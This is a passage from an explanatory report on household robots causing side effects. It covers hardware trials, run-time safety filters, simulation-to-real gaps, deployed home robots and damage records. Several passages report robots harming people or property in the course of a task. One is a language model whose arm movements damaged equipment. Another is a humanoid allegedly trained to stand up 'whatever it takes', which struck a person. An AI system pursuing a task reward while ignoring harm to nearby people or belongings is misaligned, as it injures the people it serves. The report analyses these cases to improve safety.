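| Completed safely | 1 of 20 (5%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
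| Unsafe behaviour | 15 of 20 (75%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The paper calls this a 60% reduction in unsafe behaviour. It is a drop of 60 percentage points, or four-fifths of the original rate.

The two policies would look almost identical to a developer who measured only completion. The project page by Balaji and colleagues describes how they differed. When pouring, the policy trained on filtered recordings kept farther from the laptop. At the shelf, it made room by pushing the box of crackers instead of the glass bottles. (The page describes the other policy as trained on all the recordings, whereas the paper says only those made without health bars.)

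Each policy had only twenty trials, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The true rate of unsafe behaviour could be anywhere from about 53% to 89% for the first policy and 5% to 36% for the second. These ranges account only for chance variation between trials. A second training run on the same recordings might produce a different policy, and two tasks are weak evidence of how a policy would behave in the rest of a household.

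The researchers gave the policies the position of each object instead of camera images, so the robot never had to find the bottle or recognise it as glass. The trial is a good test of whether the robot had learned to move carefully, but it is poor evidence of how a complete household robot would perform, because even a carefully trained robot may knock over a bottle it hasn't noticed.

The researchers also judged damage by eye. They would almost certainly notice a toppled bottle or a wet laptop, but they might miss a hairline crack or strain in the robot's joints. The paper doesn't mention hiding from the judges which policy was running. This precaution matters most for the vaguer category of "unsafe contact".

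The hand-set damage settings are less of a problem here because DamageSim only had to treat glass as more fragile than cardboard for the robot to learn to push the crackers instead of the bottles. A limit of 40 instead of 15 for the wine glass would probably have led to much the same behaviour. For the same reason, the trial provides little evidence of whether the settings are accurate.

### Other hardware trials that count side effects

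Several other studies from 2026 count collisions on real robots, and in some of them the success rate would have hidden the difference.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a robot that travels to places named in an instruction. With a safety shield, the robot succeeded in 61.1% of 18 episodes and hit nothing. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in five of 18 episodes (27.8%). Because the sample is so small, the shielded robot's true collision rate could still be as high as about 18%.

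In *VLA-Stem*, by contrast, avoiding collisions also improved success. A VLA model controlled a real UR7e arm that put objects away and stacked them, with fixed or moving obstacles nearby. Without protection, the arm collided in 73–100% of trials and succeeded in 0–20%, depending on the task and the type of obstacle. Adding a small safety module trained only in simulation reduced collisions to 20–40% and raised success to 47–60%. Each combination had 15 trials, so one trial changes a rate by nearly seven percentage points.

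The difference may depend on how a collision affects the task. If hitting an obstacle stops the arm or knocks the object out of its grip, the success rate falls and the developer sees the problem. But if the arm can push the obstacle aside and carry on, the success rate stays the same.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tested a Franka arm with an obstacle on its direct route. A run-time filter kept every version of the policy safe, but success recovered only when the researchers trained the policy on more varied demonstrations. The policy had to learn how to continue after the filter pushed it off its usual path.

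*SafeDojo* also places a box in the arm's path in five tasks, including putting bread in a toaster. This makes collisions frequent enough to compare methods in ten trials each. As in *RedVLA*, the rates therefore don't measure how often the robot would hit something in ordinary use. The small hardware pilot in *SafeVLA-Bench* had no obstacle placed to cause collisions, so it may be closer to ordinary use.

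### A language model that damaged its robot

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to stop the hardware tests in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* because the robot damaged equipment. They let GPT-6 Astra choose each movement of the robot's arms from camera images, and ordinary software turned these choices into joint movements. The software checked that the arm could reach the target but didn't guarantee that the arm would avoid collisions on the way.

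Astra did well in simulation by the usual measure, success rate. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks, it succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 episodes, a higher average than any of the 40 published policies on the leaderboard. On real hardware, it repeatedly ordered unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these caused damage, but nobody was hurt.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports 33 recorded trials before the halt. Zhang and colleagues describe the trials they kept as a selective sample that can't establish how reliable Astra is on real robots. They don't give a damage rate, which would be hard to interpret anyway because the tests stop when a robot breaks its own arm. The most destructive systems may therefore produce the fewest results.

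The damage looks more like clumsiness than a shortcut. The researchers didn't train Astra on these tasks, so no task reward in their experiment could have taught it to ignore obstacles. They observed that it understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely. In one simulated episode, it knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next one, which couldn't have helped because the task was to build the tower. Astra succeeded at that task in 2% of episodes, compared with 78.7% for the best published policy. The researchers can't tell whether Astra lacked physical knowledge, couldn't see well enough or struggled with the controls.

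RoboDojo scores success and partial progress but not damage, so Astra's first place was no indication of what would happen on hardware. A damage score might have been, since the toppled tower shows that Astra already had trouble with nearby objects in simulation. No one has tested whether a damage score would have helped, so the case shows a weakness only in simulated success rates.

### How well simulation predicts real side effects

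Simulation seems fairly good at showing which of two policies is more careful. Policies trained on the filtered recordings were more careful both in OmniGibson and on the real arm. The obstacle checks in *SafeHarness* helped the GPT-5.5 agent about as much on a real table as in simulation, although the two tests used different tasks and measures of avoidance.

There is much less evidence that simulation can predict the actual rate of side effects. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also passes on the robot. The comparisons they cite cover only success rates. In one, robot programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones.

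The best figures comparing safety in simulation and on hardware come from a wheeled robot. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a safety rate of 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% over 500 real trials. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the real trials, so a robot can be less reliable on hardware without being less safe.

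This was a favourable case because the laboratory matched the simulated layout and safety depended on keeping a distance from obstacles, which a simulator can calculate accurately. Whether an arm breaks a glass depends on friction, grip and the exact force of a blow, which simulators handle less well. In the SafeVLA-Bench pilot, objects slipped from the real gripper but hardly ever from the simulated one, which points to such a gap.

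The successful transfers also tended to avoid the hardest part of perception. Balaji and colleagues supplied the positions of objects, and the safety module in *VLA-Stem* got obstacle positions from printed tags read by an extra camera. The shield in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* used a laser scanner. A household robot would have to spot an untagged wine glass among other dishes, and many sensors detect glass poorly.

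Simulated health is even less well tested as a measure of how bad the damage would be. Balaji and colleagues argue that their results show DamageSim represents real damage accurately enough. Their trial on a real robot supports this for teaching a robot to avoid fragile things, but they never compare simulated loss of health with measured breakage. They could test this by knocking over cheap glasses at different speeds and checking whether DamageSim predicts which ones break.

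Estimating a real damage rate would also take many more trials. A robot that damages something once in ten attempts has a 15% chance of getting through 18 trials without an accident. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 trials without any damage. Even at 1%, a robot that does ten chores a day would damage something every ten days on average.

Simulation can supply thousands of trials, but someone has to check that its damage rate matches reality. The most direct way would be to run several policies in a real kitchen and a simulated copy of it, and count the side effects in both. Researchers used this kind of paired test to discover that simulated robots were sliding along walls. None of the household-arm trials described here reports a paired test for damage.

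## Checking movements before they are carried out

A roboticist could reply that a household robot doesn't need a careful policy. The policy only proposes movements, and established engineering can stop the bad ones through motion planning, force limits, compliant joints and run-time filters. These protections work the same way whether the bad movements result from the reward, the demonstrations or a simulator flaw, and most can be added without retraining the policy. Keeping an arm away from a glass is also much easier than doing the dishes.

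How well these protections work depends on what each one has to know about the room.

### How the protections work

Motion planning replaces the policy's movement with one that a program computes in advance. One common method, RRT*, tries random arm positions, discards any in which the arm would overlap an obstacle, and links the rest until they form a path to the goal. The program needs the position and shape of everything within reach, as well as the arm's target position. *VLSA* argues that overriding a VLA model in this way also discards what the model has inferred about the task.

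A gentler method keeps the policy's path and changes only the speed. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) calculate all the space that the robot and any moving object could occupy over the next moments. The robot continues only if it could still stop in time. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping movement that passed the check. The program must know roughly where moving objects are and how fast they can go. Braking works well when a hand passes through the path, but if a vase stands there, the robot stops in front of it and never finishes the task.

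A force or energy limit allows contact but keeps it gentle. One version of Römer and colleagues' filter lets the robot touch a person only if the robot's kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2$, is below a threshold for pain or injury. The right threshold depends on the part of the body touched, whether the robot's edge is sharp, and whether the person could be trapped.

A movement limit that protects people may still let a robot knock over a glass. A wine glass that weighs 150 grams, with its centre of gravity 10 cm above a base of 3.5 cm radius, takes about 0.009 joules to tip over. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kg moving at 10 cm per second has 0.015 joules of kinetic energy, which is enough to topple the glass but too little to hurt anyone. If the motors keep pushing, an even slower arm will topple it.

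Compliant joints give way when the arm meets resistance. Software can produce a similar effect through impedance control, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists among the fast checks that can run alongside a VLA model. It makes the arm behave like a spring:

$$F=k\,(x_{\text{target}}-x)$$

If the stiffness $k$ is 200 newtons per metre and an obstacle holds the arm 5 cm short of its target, the arm pushes with 10 newtons. Compliance requires no knowledge of the room, so it is a useful last defence. But it takes effect only after contact, and 10 newtons is enough to slide a mug off a counter.

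#### The control barrier condition

Many run-time filters use a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a simple distance limit,

$$h=d-d_{\min},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the arm to an obstacle and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. The filter requires

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The closer the arm gets, the more slowly it may approach. With $d_{\min}=5$ cm and $\alpha=2$ per second, the arm can approach at up to 40 cm per second from 25 cm away, and at up to 10 cm per second from 10 cm away. At 5 cm it can't approach at all.

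At each step, the filter selects the movement closest to the policy's proposal that meets this condition:

$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

Suppose the arm is 10 cm from a glass, and the policy outputs a velocity of 30 cm per second towards it and 10 cm per second sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the glass to 10 cm per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm begins to steer around the glass.

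If the arm starts outside the limit and follows its commands accurately, it never crosses the limit. The filter needs the shape and position of each obstacle, and the speed of any that move. It also needs information about which objects the robot is supposed to touch, since otherwise it would keep the gripper away from the mug the robot has to pick up.

### Geometric filters on SafeLIBERO

*VLSA* tests such a filter, AEGIS, on SafeLIBERO, the set of tabletop tasks with added obstacles. A vision-language model identifies the object in the scene most likely to get in the way. A second program finds that object in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space. AEGIS then encloses the object and the robot's hand in separate ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and applies the barrier condition to the distance between them. The final calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

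With the VLA model π0.5, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, and the success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose because collisions had often spoiled the task, for example when a toppled obstacle hid the target. On the longer tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

*VLSA* proves that the hand won't hit the obstacle, but only if the filter identifies the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the hand. The method doesn't ensure that these conditions hold. To remove stray readings, it discards the 20% of depth points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can make the obstacle look smaller than it is. The method also ignores the rest of the arm.

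*VLSA* doesn't give a safe success rate. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS and compared it with their own filter, which covers the whole arm and whatever the gripper holds. Their filter maps the occupied space and solves an equation for a function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space. The filter uses this function as $h$, so it doesn't need to pick out a single obstacle.

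| | Success | No collision | Safe success | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% | 30.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% | 13.7% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% | 3.4% |

Each row covers 1,600 episodes. Both filters roughly tripled the safe success rate without changing the policy, which strongly supports the roboticist's reply. VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS but didn't complete more tasks safely. It sometimes blocked the policy from reaching an object it kept trying to pick up.

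When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of their filter, the safe success rate dropped from 52.1% to 38.0%. A filter that protects only the robot's own surface can let a carried pan knock a glass off the table.

The tests favoured the filters because the simulator supplied noiseless measurements and Wilkinson and colleagues told AEGIS which object was the obstacle. VLPSA still had collisions in 8.8% of episodes. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these to obstacles the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a simulator artefact in which invisible contact shapes pushed the arm off course.

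### Filters on real arms

The best hardware evidence comes from *Intervention-Robust VLA*, which used an AEGIS-style filter on a real arm with an obstacle blocking its direct path. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. Without the filter, policies trained on ordinary demonstrations collided in every trial, even though those demonstrations contained no collisions and showed the same kinds of obstacle off to one side. With the filter, no policy collided in the 240 trials with familiar obstacles.

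If all the trials had the same risk, the true collision rate would probably be below about 1.5%. That estimate applies only to one prominent obstacle in a laboratory, which the filter had been set up to find, and not to a cluttered counter.

The filter often prevented the robot from finishing because it pushed the arm off its usual path. π0.5 succeeded in 30% of the sponge trials and 45% of the drawer trials without the filter, but in only 5% of each with it. After training on the same number of demonstrations with more varied paths, the robot succeeded in 65–75% of the sponge trials and 75–90% of the drawer trials with the filter on.

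The varied demonstrations couldn't replace the filter. Without it, the retrained policies avoided collisions in the sponge task in 65–80% of trials with familiar obstacles and 35–50% of trials with unfamiliar ones. A developer therefore needs both, which weakens the claim that a filter makes the policy's training unimportant.

Römer and colleagues found an even larger loss of success in simulation, with a ball moving across the table. The unfiltered policy succeeded in 91% of episodes with its usual controller. Its average success rate fell to 4% with a barrier filter and to 69–72% with braking along the intended path. They also tested braking on a real arm working close to people and report 37% better success than with reactive filters.

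The other hardware evidence is more limited. *VLSA* shows its real-robot results only on video. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrate their filter on a real arm that moves a banana through clutter, and in a long trial where a person and a ball get in the way, but they give no collision rate. They used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras to watch a space 1.5 metres across. A robot that carries its own cameras around a home would have more blind spots.

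### Trying movements in an exact copy of the simulator

When a task requires contact, a robot can't avoid side effects just by keeping its distance. If it takes a bowl from a stack, for example, what matters is how hard it presses and what else moves. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, tests a filter that predicts these effects by trying each movement in an exact copy of the simulator. All its results are in simulation.

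The policy proposes half a second of movement at a time. The robot carries out the first half of it and then asks the policy again. At each of these decisions, the filter:

1. saves the exact state of the simulator, runs the proposed movement, and restores the state;
2. lets the robot go ahead if the movement broke no rule;
3. otherwise tries 15 other movements that the same policy could have produced, and selects the one with the fewest violations;
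4. if all 16 break a rule, also tries lifting the gripper by about 2 cm, either straight up or slightly away from the nearest object, and uses one of these if it causes fewer violations.

The rules and limits come from *SafeVLA-Bench*, except for a looser tilt limit on LIBERO-10, a group of longer tabletop tasks. On LIBERO-10, the filter raised π0.5's safety rate from 70.5% to 94.0%, while success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. The safe success rate rose from 62.0% to 81.5%, so the share of episodes that succeeded unsafely fell from 26% to 1.5%. The filter changed the movement at only 4.9% of decisions. It also raised the safety rate in all seven other combinations of policy and benchmark that Bolla tested.

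The filter's results also give some evidence about why π0.5 causes side effects. When its proposed movement on LIBERO-10 was unsafe, at least one of 64 alternatives was safe in 56% of cases. In those cases, the policy could produce a safe movement but did not favor it, which is consistent with a fault in training. In the other 44%, none of the policy's alternatives was safe.

Much of the filter's safety benefit came from the simple lift. A version that tried only the two lifts whenever the proposed movement was unsafe came within 3.5 points of the full filter's safety rate, but it lowered success by 7 points instead of 5. A version without the lifts, which chose only among the policy's own movements, fell 9.5 points short of the full filter's safety rate.

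#### Recognising danger and choosing a movement

A real robot has no exact copy of the kitchen, so Bolla also tested learned critics, models that estimate how likely a movement is to break a rule. The usual measure of such a model is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen dangerous case a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two dangerous cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the dangerous case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

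The critics' AUROC across all decisions was as high as 0.864, but this mainly reflected how dangerous the situation was, since a critic that wasn't given the proposed movement scored just as high. When the critics ranked 16 movements from the same position, their AUROC was only 0.551 to 0.560, barely above the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

A critic with a high AUROC could therefore be used as an alarm but would be a poor way to choose the next movement. More suitable training data might help, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe movements. The result applies to the critics Bolla trained and may not hold for other learned models.

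#### Errors in the copy

Bolla then gave the exact filter slightly wrong object positions. On LIBERO-Spatial, a group of shorter tasks, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the gain in safety. On LIBERO-10 it removed 34%. Some of this loss came from the 5 mm limit on moving other objects. If the error makes an object appear to have moved too far already, the filter can't detect a new push. When Bolla corrected for that effect, the loss was 39% on LIBERO-Spatial and 21% on LIBERO-10.

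Some position errors can also be large even when the median error is small. A program that estimated positions from images had a median error of only 0.56 mm for objects that weren't part of the task, but a tenth of those errors exceeded 3.4 mm, and its errors were larger for the objects the robot was handling. Using its estimates lost more of the gain from checking movements than random errors with about the same median did. On LIBERO-10, a 10% error in friction impaired the choice of movement more than a 9 mm error in position, and a household robot rarely has data on how slippery a plate is.

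Accuracy matters in Bolla's tests because the robot works within millimetres of things it mustn't push. A filter that keeps the arm 5 cm from everything can tolerate an error of 3 mm, but it also stops the robot from reaching into a crowded cupboard.

The check is also too slow. The robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second, but the check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average when the proposed movement was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it wasn't. Bolla measured this on a machine with eight virtual processors, so faster hardware would help, but the check would still need the exact positions and friction of everything in a kitchen.

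### Harms that a distance limit misses

A robot can carry a full cup of water over an open laptop without touching it. A filter that checks only for collisions allows this, because the space above the laptop is empty. To block this movement, the filter must also account for the water in the cup and the chance that it spills and ruins the laptop.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to add this knowledge. Their program builds a labelled 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 images. For each object, it queries the model on whether what the robot is holding would be unsafe above, below or around that object. If the answer is yes for the space above a laptop, the program extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and treats the whole column as an obstacle. The program also uses the model to determine whether the robot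 should keep the held object level and whether it should approach some things more slowly. To slow the approach, the filter lowers its limit on approach speed.

People steered a real arm through several scenes, and the researchers measured the share of time in which the robot broke a rule.

| Held object and scene | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water, near a laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
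| Lit candle, near balloons and a paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Dry sponge, near books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge but did almost nothing about the candle. The zeros in the last column show only that the filter enforces the rules the language model produced. The researchers counted violations of those rules, so a danger the model missed wouldn't appear in the table.

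The researchers tested the rules separately against a list of more than 50 they had written themselves. When the program queried the language model about one pair of objects at a time, the model produced 99% of the rules on the list, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. For every 50 rules on the list, it would add about 33 unnecessary ones, each closing off space the robot could safely use. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their test set, so the figures may be lower for new objects.

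The filter also worked with learned policies. In a real kitchen, it stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove. In a small user study, operators who used the filter broke no rules and completed slightly more tasks per hour than those without it. A developer could therefore use the filter to collect more careful demonstrations.

Some harms are easy to recognise in an image but hard to describe as a forbidden region. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a filter to stop a real arm from spilling an open bag of sweets. A learned model predicts what the cameras will show after a movement and estimates whether a spill can still be avoided. If the estimate falls too low, a separate safety policy takes over.

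To test it, they trained a policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so nothing spilled when the bag was lifted by the wrong end, much as careless movements have no consequences in a simulator that doesn't model spills. With an open bag, the filter reduced the number of trials with spills by 63.6%, which fits a drop from 11 of 15 trials to 4. The rankings by Bolla's critics were near chance, but the filter has an easier job because it can switch to a policy trained to avoid spills instead of picking from the careless policy's own movements. The filter needed 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed people spilling the sweets. Recording that many accidents for every fragile or messy thing in a home would be impractical.

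A language model's general knowledge covers far more objects, but it doesn't include facts about a particular home, such as that a chipped bowl is an heirloom or that the papers on the table are in a deliberate order. The owner would have to tell the robot these things, as with any list of forbidden effects. A run-time filter also can't stop the robot from leaving the stove on, because there is no movement to block.

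## Household robots in use: recorded damage, standards and liability

There is little evidence so far of how much damage, if any, robots still cause in people's homes despite careful training and run-time filters. This is because the robots common in homes have no arms to break things with, and those with arms are rare and usually have a person watching or steering them.

### Which robots are in homes, and who steers them

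Robot vacuums are the only household robots in wide use, with tens of millions sold. Humanoids are much less common. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. Zhou put the number doing practical work in the low thousands and said most of the rest were for entertainment. His estimate isn't limited to homes, so the number doing household chores is even lower.

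1X has the most specific plans for homes. When it opened orders for NEO, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich said in *NEO Home Robot* (2025) that the robot would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights by itself from the first day. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its factory could build 10,000 robots a year and that the first ones were going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing. It planned to start customer deliveries later in 2026. In the autumn, Market Business News still described home deliveries as company plans, not evidence of widespread use.

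1X's *NEO* page says that the robot works "autonomously by default", which doesn't specify what share of the chores it can finish alone. When the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at the company's headquarters in October 2025, the robot completed no task by itself, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* quotes chief executive Bernt Børnich as expecting NEO to do most things in the home autonomously when it shipped, with varying quality at first. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, July 2026) praised the touch sensors and force control in NEO's hands but said that the robot still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

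A Chinese cleaning service shows more clearly how a robot works in a customer's home. For The Straits Times article *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, a reporter in Shenzhen paid 149 yuan (about US$20) for three hours with a housekeeper, an engineer and Quanta X1 Pro, a two-armed robot on wheels. The robot reportedly works mostly by itself. It straightened chairs, put shoes on a rack, folded four garments and threw away some rubbish, while the housekeeper did almost everything else. The engineer stood by in case the robot got stuck or broke something. He lifted it over the threshold, twice fixed a loose wire and took out a rubbish bag that the robot couldn't remove. The maker, X Square Robot, says its robots have worked in nearly 200 homes.

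Tau Robotics, the San Francisco start-up with remotely guided cleaning robots, has opened its pilot to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. Accounts differ on how much the robots do on their own. Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* quotes a customer who said that a person controlled the robot for the whole visit, while the chief executive describes an AI system that people supervise and mostly direct. He expects to phase out the human technicians around 2028 or 2029.

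Figure's robots had a 56% success rate in trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in unfamiliar homes. A version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour had a 9% success rate. These were tests, not a commercial service, and Tesla is further from offering one. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* reports that Tesla plans its first commercial shipments for 2027.

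Heavy use of remote operators makes the damage record harder to interpret. If a person steering the robot knocks over a lamp, the accident is not evidence about the robot's reward function. It may still affect later robots, because 1X uses its experts' remote sessions to teach NEO new chores.

### What vacuums have damaged

In the best-known case of damage by a household robot, Jesse Newton of Arkansas wrote on Facebook in 2016 that his Roomba vacuum had run into his puppy's feces during the night and spread them through the house. An incomplete objective partly explains the damage. A vacuum that measures its work by the floor area it has covered would count the smeared rug as clean.

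A better objective wouldn't have helped that Roomba, because it couldn't tell dog mess from carpet. It also followed programmed routines, not a policy trained by trial and error, so training that ignored side effects can't be the cause. The maker, iRobot, addressed the problem by improving the sensing in its Roomba j7, launched in 2021, which uses a front camera to recognise cables and solid pet waste. iRobot promised to replace any j7 that failed to avoid the waste, but the promise didn't cover damage to rugs.

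The same explanation fits an accident in South Korea in 2015. The Guardian reported that a robot vacuum pulled in the hair of a woman asleep on her floor, and emergency workers had to free her. The vacuum was built to pick up hair and could not recognise that this hair belonged to someone. Vacuums catch cables for a similar reason, since a loose charging cable on a carpet is hard for a bump sensor to detect. Even an objective that counted only clean floor would discourage tangles, because a tangled brush stops the vacuum from cleaning.

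Robot vacuums therefore cause damage mostly because they are unable to avoid it. They also show that a good enough sensor can remove a class of side effects without a change to the objective, which supports the view that some damage by humanoids will disappear as their vision improves.

### A year with a humanoid

Emily Kate Genatowski, a doctoral candidate at the University of Vienna, shares her flat with a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) summarises her talk about the first year. The robot detects obstacles, but it also gestures and is sometimes clumsy. It broke several cups and vases and all of her wine glasses.

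This is the clearest report of a humanoid breaking things in a real home. It is one person's account, and Alvy's summary gives neither the number of hours nor a description of how each object broke. The Recursive's *what really happens when you live with a humanoid robot* notes that Genatowski founded a start-up that works on insurance and liability for robots, so she has a business interest in the subject. More detail would therefore be useful, but her interest is no reason to doubt that the glasses broke.

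Training that ignored side effects is a plausible cause here. If the developers designed or trained the gestures in an empty space, nothing in that process would have discouraged a wide arm swing next to a shelf. This isn't specification gaming, because hitting a glass doesn't make a gesture any better. The robot may also have failed to detect the glasses, since many depth sensors have trouble with transparent objects. A developer could test this by placing an opaque cup where a glass had stood. If the robot still hit it, poor detection of glass would not be the whole cause.

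The reviews describe near misses and drops but no breakage. SMARTmania reports that NEO almost fell over while closing a dishwasher in an early test, though a person was steering it. In Shenzhen, three of the six things that Quanta put away or folded fell. It dropped a pair of shoes, and a pair of trousers and a cardigan slipped off the couch. The falls did no harm to shoes and clothes, but plates would have broken. Quanta also threw out a leaflet that it had classed as rubbish. The reporter didn't object, but if a robot threw out an unpaid bill, no collision sensor could detect that side effect.

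These drops look like clumsiness rather than specification gaming. X Square Robot may well score a folding attempt without considering whether the cardigan touched the floor first, but dropping it slowed the robot down and had no benefit.

### Falls, kicks and a damaged refrigerator

The injury most often blamed on training happened at a public show. Futurism describes footage of a Unitree G1 losing its balance in front of a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it, and the robot, thrashing on the ground, hit him in the nose and made it bleed. Eren Chen, who says he works for another robot maker, Booster Robotics, blamed reinforcement learning. He wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall".

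If Chen is right, this is the vase problem with a person in place of the vase. A robot that practises getting up in an empty simulated room earns reward for being upright, and a violent kick carries no penalty because there is nobody to hit. The explanation is plausible, but Chen appears to work for a competitor, and Futurism quotes nothing from Unitree about how it trained the robot. Another explanation fits the footage about as well. A robot that has learned to balance only while upright may move wildly once it is on its back, because it never practised in that position. Futurism adds that other G1s often, but not always, thrash after a fall, which doesn't show which explanation is correct.

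If the first explanation is right, Unitree would have to penalise fast or forceful movements while the robot gets up, and put simulated people near it. If the second is right, it would have to train the robot on falls, or make the joints go slack as soon as the robot detects one. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids may thrash around and hit someone nearby as they try to get up. His warning is evidence that the hazard exists, but it doesn't show the cause.

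Other falls have involved a lost connection. A column in Mint describes a humanoid at a 2026 conference in Beijing that lost its remote link, collapsed, and kept jerking until staff pinned it down and switched it off. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected. The main causes were probably the lost connection and the lack of a safe response to it. A reward that ignored side effects might explain the jerking, but not the collapse.

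Futurism also describes a G1 that kicked a man in the groin while imitating his martial arts moves. The robot seems to have copied the movement as instructed, without adjusting for where the man was standing. This is closer to a careless demonstration than to a faulty reward, because a kick that is harmless in empty space becomes dangerous when the robot repeats it within reach of someone.

The most serious allegation is against Figure. In a November 2025 lawsuit, a former employee claimed that one of its robots malfunctioned, narrowly missed a worker and punched a refrigerator, leaving a deep gash in the steel door. Figure told CNBC that his allegations were false. Even if the account is accurate, it is some evidence of how hard a humanoid can hit but almost none about training, because "malfunction" could mean anything from a failed sensor to a bad policy.

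### Why these reports can't give a rate

Calculating a damage rate requires a count of accidents and a count of tasks or hours in use, and neither exists for home humanoids. Videos of dramatic accidents spread, while minor damage such as a chipped plate makes no news. Demonstrations and reviews are biased toward showing too little damage, because companies choose which demonstrations to publish and reviewers usually see a robot for only a few hours.

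Even when the reviewer is honest, a short review is a weak test of whether a robot causes damage. If a robot causes damage in 1% of its tasks, a reviewer who watches ten tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no damage.

Official data don't show how often household robots damage property. The US government estimates product injuries from a sample of hospital emergency departments, so these estimates leave out accidents that damage only property. Manufacturers have to report certain serious hazards and injuries, but they have no general duty in the United States or the European Union to report that a robot damaged a customer's belongings.

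The closest thing to a survey is a poll about trust, reported in Hughes-Castleberry's *'Maybe robots can maintain houseplants'*. Of more than 600 Live Science readers, 42% would let a humanoid do their chores and 36% wouldn't trust one with their dishes or data. The readers chose to take part, and the second answer combines breakage with privacy, so the poll doesn't measure either one.

### What a one per cent chance costs in a year

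An invented example shows why small rates matter. If a robot does 20 tasks a day and each has a 1% chance of a damaging side effect, the expected number in a year is

$$20\times365\times0.01=73.$$

Twenty tasks a day is a heavy but possible workload. Quanta took nine minutes to fold a cardigan, and at that rate twenty tasks would take three hours. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that NEO runs for about four hours on a charge.

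The cost depends on what breaks. Suppose that 60 of the 73 accidents only need wiping up, 12 each destroy something worth $10, and one destroys a laptop worth $500. The total is $620 a year, and the laptop accounts for about four-fifths of it. By comparison, NEO's planned subscription costs $499 a month. The owner might be able to afford the damage, but would have to deal with an accident every five days on average, which defeats much of the purpose of having a robot.

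The 1% is a round number, not an estimate. In the simulated kitchen tests, a far larger share of successful episodes included rule violations, but many of those violations would have broken nothing. A robot that spends most of its day folding towels could also cause much less damage than one that washes glasses.

The accident rate per task would have to fall to 1 in 7,300, or about 0.014%, to bring the expected number down to one accident a year. A developer would need roughly 22,000 tasks in a row without damage to be reasonably confident of having reached that rate. One robot would take three years to complete that many tasks, and a fleet of 100 would take 11 days. Companies with robots in homes are therefore in the best position to measure the rate, if they record damage as carefully as they record completed chores.

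### Safety standards

Safety standards and product-safety law apply to household robots before or during sale, and liability law applies after something has gone wrong. The table shows the main rules.

| Rule | Date | Does it cover broken belongings? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, for personal care robots | Published in 2014, with a revision for service robots more widely | In part, since it can include property as well as people |
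| ISO/TS 15066, for robots working beside people | Published in 2016 | No, it limits contact with the human body |
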